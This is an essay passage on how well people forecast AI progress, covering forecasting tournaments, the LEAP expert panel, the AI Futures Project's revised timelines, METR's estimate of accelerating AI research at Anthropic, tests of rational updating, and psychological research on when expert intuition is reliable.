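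Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. The institute measured differences in standard deviations, based on the typical spread of individual scores. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile.

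Even so, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules that require no knowledge of the subject. One predicts that nothing will change, and the other extends the current trend, much like the rule that beat most players in Paich and Sterman's simulated market. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not occur or slow-changing quantities that kept following their trends.

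Unlikely events can make a no-change rule look better than it is. Suppose that 20 unrelated events each have a 2% chance of happening within three years. A forecaster who knows this gives each event 2%, while the rule assigns 0%. The chance that none of the events happens is $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%, and in that case the rule gets a perfect score and beats the forecaster. A fair comparison would require many more questions or a much longer wait.

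The result is also an average over several subjects. A no-change rule must have done badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose much further than participants expected, so its success on other subjects is no reason to use it for AI.

Combining forecasts helped more than expertise did. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat trend extrapolation. Taking a median works because guesses that are too high offset guesses that are too low. It can't remove an error that most participants share, and most of them guessed too low on AI.

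### Short-range accuracy and risk by 2100

The institute compared participants' accuracy on short-range questions with their estimates of various long-term risks, hoping to learn whose views about 2100 deserve more trust. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not consistently hold any particular view.

The institute compared short-range accuracy with beliefs about 2100, and nobody yet knows which of those beliefs are accurate, so this result doesn't show that short-range skill is useless over the long range. A group of 160 forecasters could have 40 people in each combination of accurate or inaccurate on short-range questions and worried or unworried about 2100. The correlation between accuracy and worry would then be zero. If a catastrophe happened in 2080, the 80 worried people would have been closer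 to the truth, and if the century passed safely, the other 80 might well have been. The correlation would be zero in both cases, which means only that we can't choose between the two camps by asking which has the better record so far.

A narrow spread of skill can also hide a real relationship. Among all the children in a school, age is a good guide to height, but within a single class it is a poor one, because everyone is nearly the same age. Something similar happens when forecasters are nearly equal in skill and luck accounts for much of the difference in their scores. A simple formula describes the effect:

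$$r = \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}}$$

Here $r$ is the observed correlation between scores and beliefs, and $\rho$ is the correlation between lasting skill and beliefs. $s$ is the spread of lasting skill among the participants, and $e$ is the spread that luck adds to their scores. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.5, a fairly strong relationship. If skill and luck spread the scores equally, $r$ is 0.35. If luck spreads them four times as widely, $r$ is 0.12. With 169 people, chance alone typically moves a correlation by about 0.08, so 0.12 would be hard to distinguish from zero.

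Skill probably varied little among the tournament's participants, since the institute recruited experts and proven forecasters, and they did far better than the public. The 0.18 gap between groups fits this, but it doesn't measure how much individuals differed.

Estimates of extinction risk are also unstable, which further weakens any correlation. When the institute surveyed the public, people gave estimates about a million times lower if asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. An employee of the institute, replying to a comment on the announcement, thought the tournament's participants would be less susceptible to this, but the institute had not tested it.

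The experts did expect faster AI progress than the superforecasters, and they were closer to the truth. That is some evidence for trusting them more about AI risk, especially if their fears depend on AI advancing quickly. But the evidence is limited, because predicting how fast AI will learn mathematics is different from predicting whether it will kill anyone.

Even in 2100, it may be hard to tell which group was right about extinction. Anyone scoring the forecasts will be doing so because humanity survived, and the median superforecaster gave survival a 99% chance and the median expert 94%. Someone who started out thinking the two groups equally likely to be right should then favour the superforecasters by 99 to 94, or about 51% to 49%.

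The institute is also testing how well people predict the other participants' answers as an early indicator of accuracy. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of every risk. It is unclear whether their forecasts for 2100 are more accurate, because predicting what other participants believe is a different skill from predicting what will happen.

Direct evidence about long-range accuracy is scarce. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that older long-range forecasts seldom came with numerical probabilities and could rarely be compared with a simple baseline. One exception is *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), which scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not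 on every topic. The researchers deliberately chose outcomes that rarely change, so their results may not apply to a technology that changes every month.

Researchers have the same problem with AI systems that make forecasts. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that these systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that we don't yet know how quickly their success fades on other kinds of question.

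The next questions resolve in 2030, when the institute will be able to compare accuracy over three years with accuracy over eight. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### A monthly panel

The institute now asks for forecasts every month. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel began surveys in June 2025 and became public that November. *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and staff of AI companies, as well as 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The surveys will run for three years. Some questions resolve within months, and the institute plans to score the answers and repeat many of the questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario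 Analysis* (2026) points out that following the same people over time may help distinguish real changes of mind from noise.

The Forecasting Research Institute first repeated a question in April and May 2026. Panelists rated AI's likely impact on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that over nine months the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. But while 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered theirs by more than one level. With only two surveys, it is hard to tell how many of these people had learned something and how many would have answered differently on any other day.

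Some feedback arrived before the survey closed. Panelists forecast how long a software task AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. When the survey opened, the evaluator METR had put this at 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, with more than seven months of the year left, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

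Panelists also underestimated AI on other questions, as panel member Benjamin Todd describes in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In 2025, only 23% of the experts expected AI to master FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. AI's score reached 94% in September 2026. The experts had given a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies reached $100 billion by July.

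Todd found that superforecasters and the public were furthest behind and experts did somewhat better, which is the same order as in the tournament's AI questions. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. His article informally checks selected questions and includes his own forecasts, so it can't replace a full scoring of the panel.

Todd also says he learned from two mistakes. He had assumed that the faster progress since 2024 might partly fade, and he had not appreciated that a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. This looks like double-loop learning, because he changed his beliefs about how AI progresses as well as his numbers. But this is one person's account, and anyone who had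 raised every forecast would also have done better in a year when AI kept exceeding expectations.

Some of the panel's questions are settled only by the panelists' own opinions. One asks when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Another asks what share of panelists will say in December 2030 that AI progress has been slow, moderate or rapid. The average expert expected 23% to choose "rapid". The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected it after readers objected. A panelist can score well on such questions by knowing what the others think, even if the whole panel is mistaken.

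Monthly surveys can't speed up feedback about the largest risks either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' estimate of an AI-related catastrophe as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Suppose another expert thought a catastrophe by 2030 was ten times as likely, at 3%. If none happens by then, the two forecasts will score almost the same, because they gave that outcome a 99.7% and a 97% chance.

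## Revising dates before the event arrives

Forecasters can revise their predictions long before anyone can score them, and others can study those revisions in the meantime. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group whose members include Eli Lifland and former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has one of the fullest records of such revisions. From April 2025 to January 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates for advanced AI later by two to four years. By November 2026, they had moved them earlier by at least as much.

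### From "AI 2027" to November 2026

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which AI takes over coding and then becomes superintelligent, all during 2027. The team thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but the most likely year can still be improbable and can come before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and the rest to later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the running total first passes 50%. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of the co-authors, suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. The team kept 2027 partly because it "would be annoying to change".

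In January 2026, several newspapers reported that the AI Futures Project had pushed back its prediction. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected that some of them had compared its old most likely year with a new median, which made the change look larger than it was.

The table therefore compares medians only for the same milestone. An Automated Coder is an AI that a company would keep over all its human software engineers. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. AGI here means an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

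| Milestone | Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Estimates of the gap between benchmarks and real work; Lifland added time in case the model was wrong |
| AGI | November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Progress slower than in the scenario; early results from a new model |
| AGI | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The new model, with personal adjustments |
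| AGI | April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding |
| Automated Coder | December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 | The new model |
| Automated Coder | April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | Faster growth in the length of coding tasks AI can do |
| Automated Coder | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Three methods that gave similar dates |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | August 2026 | end of 2028 | – | As above |
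| Superhuman AI Researcher | November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 | METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic |

Forecasters revise their dates in response to both measurements and impressions. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for the length of coding tasks AI can complete from 5.5 months to 4, mostly because of new data. He also lowered the length of tasks he thought an Automated Coder would need to manage, from those that take a person three years to those that take one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

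The forecasters also got some outcome feedback along the way, because the scenario contained predictions for 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this estimate to 75%. Based on this result, Kokotajlo lengthened the rest of the schedule to match the slower pace.

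The August update shows how sensitive these dates are. One simple method in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, starts from how much AI speeds up programmers, $u$, and assumes that the extra speed, $u-1$, doubles every $d$ months. The time left until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder, $u^*$, is

$$T = d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{u^*-1}{u-1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo thought AI was making programmers twice as fast, that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast, and that the extra speed doubled every five months. Reaching the Automated Coder would then take 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts it in May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would move the date to November 2027. Changing this one very uncertain number by six weeks moves the forecast by six months.

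The agreement between the three methods is less reassuring because the same people chose the inputs for all of them. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. The medians also don't show how unsure the forecasters were. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would take until after October 2070.

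### METR's estimate and the missing evidence

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues name one report as the biggest reason for their November change. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic that late summer and autumn, interviewing employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

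The estimate uses an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

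The cause of the extra speed matters to a forecaster as much as its size. If AI is speeding up the research, better AI should speed it up further, in a reinforcing loop, whereas a gain from a single new technique may fade. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the total speed-up is 1.9, 80% of the extra 0.9 gives a speed-up from AI of about 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. If the total is 1.4, the speed-up from AI would be about 1.3.

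In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. To update it, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, and the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher became February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Filtering works if the model is sound and we just didn't know which of its futures we were in. But a result this unlikely under the model is also a reason to doubt the model, and the forecasters say they haven't worked out where it went wrong.

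Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of AI progress would be such a large effect. Progress comes from bigger training runs as well as better algorithms, so doubling it would require algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work would have to speed up four to nine times, the square of the increase in algorithmic progress. Allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, she estimates that the required speedup is about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

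The match is less impressive than it looks. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd cites a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain earlier in 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimated that the real gain was about 1.6-fold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster, so outsiders can't check it. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, points out that the missing material includes the reasons for thinking AI is the main cause of the acceleration. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

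It may still be right to trust METR, which was free to publish its overall conclusions. But everyone who brought their dates forward because of this report relied on the judgment of the same few people, so ten such revisions would not be ten separate confirmations.

### Those who expect it later

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the new dates moved in the right direction but puts a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting, and complains that they should have changed their minds months earlier because the companies had been describing their progress openly. His *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

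Others doubted the short dates before METR's report appeared. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) argued that fully automating AI research before 2028 would probably require a breakthrough large enough to break the existing trend. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicted that Anthropic's forecast would be clearly proven wrong by mid-2027. METR's findings weaken the first argument because the trend does seem to have changed, but the faster trend is still far from full automation.

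A sceptic can also accept the acceleration but question whether it will last. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That could be a one-time gain. METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration of late 2025.

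Some people expect AGI to arrive late because they think benchmarks are weak evidence about it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* distinguishes this view from expecting low scores. Faster growth in benchmark scores gives people with this view little reason to change their date. They would want to see AI doing more of the actual work first.

### What AI researchers said in repeated surveys

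Katja Grace and colleagues have repeatedly asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016, the combined answers of 352 researchers gave a 50% chance by 2061. A similar survey in 2022 gave 2060, only one year earlier. In 2023, with 2,778 researchers, the date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

Lifland moved his forecast by almost the same amount over this period, from 2050 in July 2022 to 2038 in January 2024. In the AI Futures Project's history of its forecasts, he says he has forgotten exactly why, but it was probably because progress, such as GPT-4, was faster than he had expected.

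The surveys are a poor guide to how much any researcher learned, because different people answered each time. The answers also depend more on the wording of the question than on the year it was asked. In the 2023 survey, the date by which every human occupation would be fully automatable was 2116. That was 69 years later than the date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, though such machines could presumably do every job. The gap between these nearly identical questions is more than five times the revision that attracted attention.

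The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel goes back to the same people, but the question it repeated in spring 2026 was about the size of AI's impact, not a date. The average answer to that question rose.

### Do reversals show overreaction?

A good forecaster's revisions should sometimes reverse, so moving a date back by years and then forward again doesn't necessarily mean someone is chasing the news. Suppose you think a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, and you are sure that next month's news will raise this to 60%. You already have a reason to say 60%, so you should say it now. A coherent forecaster therefore expects future revisions to average zero. Rises and falls needn't be equally likely, since a 90% chance of rising by one percentage point balances a 10% chance of falling by nine.

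Dates are slightly different, because each year that passes without the event is information. If AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the ten years from the start of 2027, the median is the start of 2032. If 2027 passes without it, the median moves to the middle of 2032, even with no other news. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025, and this effect explains at most a few months of that shift.

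Their longer record looks more like underreaction. Between 2018 and 2022, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2070 to 2050, 2030, 2029 and then 2027. Lifland made five revisions between 2021 and April 2025, each to an earlier date, going from 2060 to 2031. As evidence accumulates, people who respond too weakly to it have to keep revising in the same direction, which is roughly Mowshowitz's complaint. This record is thin evidence, though. The group reconstructed some of the early figures afterwards, and Kokotajlo's 2030 figure was for a "point of no return", not AGI itself.

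Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, offer a more precise test for the probability $p$ of a fixed event. They measure uncertainty as $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is a half and zero when the forecaster is certain. They measure movement by squaring each change in $p$ and adding up the squares. For a coherent forecaster, the two must match on average:

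$$E\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n}(p_t-p_{t-1})^2\right] = E\big[\,p_0(1-p_0)-p_n(1-p_n)\,\big]$$

For example, suppose a forecaster starts at 0.5, and the news will move them to 0.7 or 0.3 with equal chances. Either way, the movement is 0.2², or 0.04, and uncertainty also falls by 0.04, from 0.25 to 0.21. Now suppose the forecaster overreacts and jumps to 0.9, then returns to 0.7. The movement is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20, but uncertainty has still fallen by only 0.04, so the overreaction shows up as 0.16 of extra movement.

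A wilder path might run 0.5, 0.3, 0.6, 0.2, 0.7:

| Change | Squared change | Uncertainty afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 to 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The movement adds up to 0.54, more than thirteen times the 0.04 fall in uncertainty, from 0.25 to 0.21. The test requires the two to be equal only on average over many forecasts, so this one path proves little. The news may have swung back and forth. In the most favourable case, where the opposite news at each step would have settled the question, a coherent forecaster would follow exactly this path about 5% of the time. Dozens of people publish forecasts about AI, so a few paths like this would be unsurprising, and people notice these paths in particular.

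The test becomes useful across many forecasts. A coherent forecaster who starts at 0.5 can't average more than 0.25 of movement, however often they revise, so an average of 0.54 over a hundred unrelated questions would be strong evidence of incoherence. AGI forecasts from a hundred people would be weaker evidence, because the same news moves them all at once.

The test requires the probability of one fixed event, so it can't be applied directly to the AI Futures Project's medians. Judging roughly from the published dates, Kokotajlo's probability of AGI before 2029 might have been 55% in April 2025, 35% in January 2026, then 45%, 50% and 75% in the three later updates. With those figures, the movement would be about 0.12 and the fall in uncertainty 0.06. Twice the expected movement on a single path is negligible evidence of overreaction. Passing the test also wouldn't show that someone knows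 anything about AI, because a person who says 50% every month passes perfectly.

### Forecasts that their readers can falsify

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project decided that its forecasts would assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Until then, its members had not thought much about this, and its documents implied that members allowed for slowdowns, though some did not. Part of the difference between older and newer dates could therefore come from a change in the question being forecast.

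The assumption makes the forecasts clearer but harder to score. If governments stop the largest training runs in 2027 and no Superhuman AI Researcher appears, the November forecast will be neither right nor wrong. Some of the forecast's readers could bring about such a halt. Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. In July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of AI companies, asked the US government to support work on ways to deliberately slow AI development.

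The forecasters also want AI progress to slow down. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose moving computing power away from research that makes AI more capable. They estimate that their plan, with a 15% cap from January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. Such a delay could make their forecast look wrong even if the beliefs behind it were true, which is the reverse of the factory manager's case, where results seemed to confirm a false belief.

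A small slowdown soon followed the November forecasts. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei had published his first essay on pacing eleven weeks earlier, before METR's report, so the November forecasts may not have caused the slowdown. Earlier forecasts may have influenced him, but there is no way to tell how much.

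The delay will hardly affect how anyone scores the forecasts. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that six weeks without pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research would continue, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher by about two weeks and AGI by about four weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout. The 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants to see in law would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and AGI by three and a half to five months.

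Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, got broadly similar results, in which a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the best model already in use during the wait, and it is only slightly behind. But Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so they checked its arithmetic without testing its assumptions.

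A larger slowdown would be much harder to allow for. Suppose a cap like Larsen and Dean's takes effect in January 2027 and a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in October 2028. The forecasters could subtract the year they attribute to the cap and conclude that they were right about 2027. A sceptic who thinks the cap achieved nothing would say their forecast was ten months too early. The arrival date can't settle the disagreement, which is about what would have happened without the cap. Publishing an estimate of the delay in advance, as Lifland did for Anthropic's six weeks, at least stops forecasters from later choosing a figure that makes their forecast look correct.

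## Which laboratory findings carry over to judging the course of AI

AI forecasters and beer game players both have to interpret results that people's reactions helped to produce, but they may not make the same mistakes. No study appears to have directly tested whether the laboratory findings carry over to judging the course of AI, so the case that they do rests mainly on how similar the tasks are.

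The table compares two laboratory games with two AI forecasts, one of a benchmark score next year and one of how AI will have changed the world by 2060.

| | Beer game | Simulated product launch | Benchmark score next year | AI's effects by 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of delay | Four game weeks or more, which pass in minutes | About four game quarters, which pass in minutes or hours | Months | 34 years |
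| Noise | None, apart from other players' orders | None | Some, such as which models come out before the deadline | Probably large, and there is only one outcome |
| Complete runs | 1 for Sterman's players, 20 for Fu and Gonzalez's | 5 | Many, but the same advances affect them all | 1 |
| Stability of the rules | Fixed | Fixed, with different settings in each run | Change with new training methods | Likely to change several times |
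| Control or prediction | Control | Control | Prediction | Prediction |
| Interim signals | Stock, backlog and incoming orders every week | 19 variables every quarter | Scores of each new model | Many, but nobody knows which ones matter |
| Effect of one's own actions | Large | Large | Usually small | Possibly large, through the forecast's readers |

In most of these respects, AI's effects by 2060 are harder to learn about than either game. Failure at the games carries over to the forecast only for mistakes that both tasks allow. Forecasters can forget what is already on its way, as players do, but they place no orders, so they can't order 50 cases of beer in a panic. The tenfold losses in Sterman's game therefore don't indicate how large errors about AI will be.

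### Kind and wicked environments

Early in the twentieth century, a physician at a New York hospital became known for diagnosing typhoid in its early stages. He felt patients' tongues, predicted typhoid, and always turned out to be right. He was infecting the patients himself because he didn't wash his hands.

In 2001, the psychologist Robin Hogarth used this story to introduce the idea of a wicked learning environment, in which feedback is poor, misleading or missing, as opposed to a kind one, in which it is accurate and plentiful. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) defines the difference more precisely. An environment is kind if the setting in which a person learns matches the setting in which they use what they learned, apart from random error.

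Their example is a personnel manager who has learned how well a test predicts performance at work. If the local university lowers its standards, the strongest candidates may stop applying. A manager who doesn't notice the change will keep judging new applicants by lessons learned from a different group.

People who forecast AI learn from the record of models up to 2026. That record is a reasonable guide to a benchmark score a few months away, but a forecast for 2060 may concern systems far more capable than any in the record, built with methods nobody has invented yet.

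More data won't correct a mismatch of this kind. Suppose new training methods raise a score by 10 points a year more than the old ones did, and luck typically shifts any single result by 20 points. With 4 results from the old methods, a forecaster's estimate of their average is typically off by 10 points. With 100 results, it is typically off by only 2, but a forecast for the new methods based on it would still be about 10 points too low.

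Hogarth and colleagues point out that a changing environment can still be kind if people can learn the pattern of change, as they do with the seasons. Much of the disagreement about extrapolating AI trends is over whether AI's pattern of change can be learned in this way. If capabilities keep growing at a steady rate, a forecaster can learn that rate from the record. Changes in the rate itself, like the one METR reported at Anthropic, are harder to learn about because the record contains so few of them.

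### When to trust a hunch

Daniel Kahneman once interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, even after results from the training school showed that the assessments were nearly worthless. Gary Klein studied fire commanders, who usually thought of only one plan and rarely needed another. The two psychologists expected to disagree about expert intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting it.

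Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that intuitive expertise develops only under particular conditions. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, and the person must have had enough opportunity to learn them, which takes long practice with quick, clear feedback. Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care, for example, could spot babies with dangerous infections before blood tests did. The nurses at first couldn't say how they knew, but researchers who questioned them closely identified the signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

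The beer game meets the condition of regularity because its rules never change. One game is too little practice, but players developed skill when Fu and Gonzalez gave them twenty. The laboratory results therefore mostly show how people perform with too little practice in a regular environment. They are less informative about an environment that may not be regular at all.

Kahneman and Klein thought long-term political forecasting belonged in that second category. They called it, to a good approximation, a "zero-validity" environment, in which no cue helps the forecaster. Their example was that the twentieth century would have gone very differently, in ways nobody can specify, if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

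Kahneman and Klein also warn that professionals can be skilled at one task but not at another that looks similar. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Financial analysts and intelligence analysts may get plenty of feedback on short-term judgments, but feedback on their long-term ones is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". An AI researcher who can tell within a day whether an experiment is working may feel just as sure about a forecast for 2040. They found that such confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy, because a wrong hunch feels the same as a right one.

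### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) searched on behalf of Open Philanthropy for results of past long-range forecasts that might show whether anyone can make them successfully. He learned very little, even though people have been making such forecasts for generations.

Many of the old forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 was that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether that would include a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else. Precise forecasts could also be hard to check. For a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, the available sources disagreed, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with the best-known studies had gone back to score them, so those forecasters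 had little incentive to be accurate and got no outcome feedback.

AI forecasters still struggle with the wording of questions. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study that asked participants for the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress before 2029. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute defined the term carefully, but some participants seemed to understand it differently, and people who misread a question learn little from finding out the answer.

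The best long-range evidence comes from Tetlock and colleagues, who scored forecasts by 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that various countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast secessions and border changes. The score for each forecast, called a Brier score, is

$$(f - x)^2$$

where $f$ is the probability given, and $x$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

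On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and the other forecasters 0.057. At 10 and 25 years, the specialists also clearly beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one based on how often changes actually occurred. On borders, they had no advantage, averaging 0.097 against 0.092 for the others.

A second measure shows how well the forecasts held up over time. It is the chance that a country that went nuclear had received a higher forecast than one that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators by Tetlock and colleagues, reports that the specialists' score fell only from 0.98 at 5 years to 0.97 at 25 years, while the other forecasters' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, the score fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

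Daniel Treisman, one of the commentators, suggested that nuclear proliferation has more regular causes than border changes do. A country needs known materials, skills and motives to build a nuclear bomb, and specialists can check for them, whereas borders change for many reasons that differ from place to place.

These results show that "zero-validity" is too strong a description of at least one kind of political forecast. But the evidence is limited, because only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, and the 1988 group had just 4 nuclear specialists and the 1997 group 11. Change is also rare in both topics.

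Forecasting AI may involve both kinds of question. The growth of computing power depends on a fairly short list of countable things, such as chips, factories and electricity, which makes it somewhat like building a bomb. AI's effects on jobs or politics could come about in as many ways as a border change. If the comparison is right, expertise should improve long-range forecasts about computing power more than long-range forecasts about society. This is little more than a guess, because it generalises from only two topics.

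The same study shows how much a good forecasting record can depend on which events happen to occur. Specialists thought nuclear war less likely over 10 and 25 years than the others did, and scored better because none occurred (0.01 against 0.06). If a war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have scored worse (0.85 against 0.73). For the century to 2097, the specialists gave nuclear war a 40% chance and the others 42%, so knowing which group had done better over 25 years wouldn't help anyone choose between their forecasts for the century.

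### What forecasters should get wrong

If the laboratory mistakes carry over, AI forecasters should make particular errors, and researchers could look for them.

Sterman's players gave a case on order only about a third of the weight they gave a case in stock. AI forecasters are likely to make the same mistake with chips that companies have ordered and models that they have trained but not released. Suppose companies are running 100 units of AI chips, will receive 60 more this year and will retire 10. They will have 150 at the end of the year. A forecaster who only extends last year's increase of 20 units will predict 120. If just 5 units were on order, the total would fall to 95, but the same forecaster would still predict 120.

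If forecasters neglect the supply line, their forecasts should therefore be too low when a lot is on its way and too high when little is. A general tendency to underestimate AI would produce only forecasts that are too low. The prediction would be less credible if errors were unrelated to how much companies were known to have on order.

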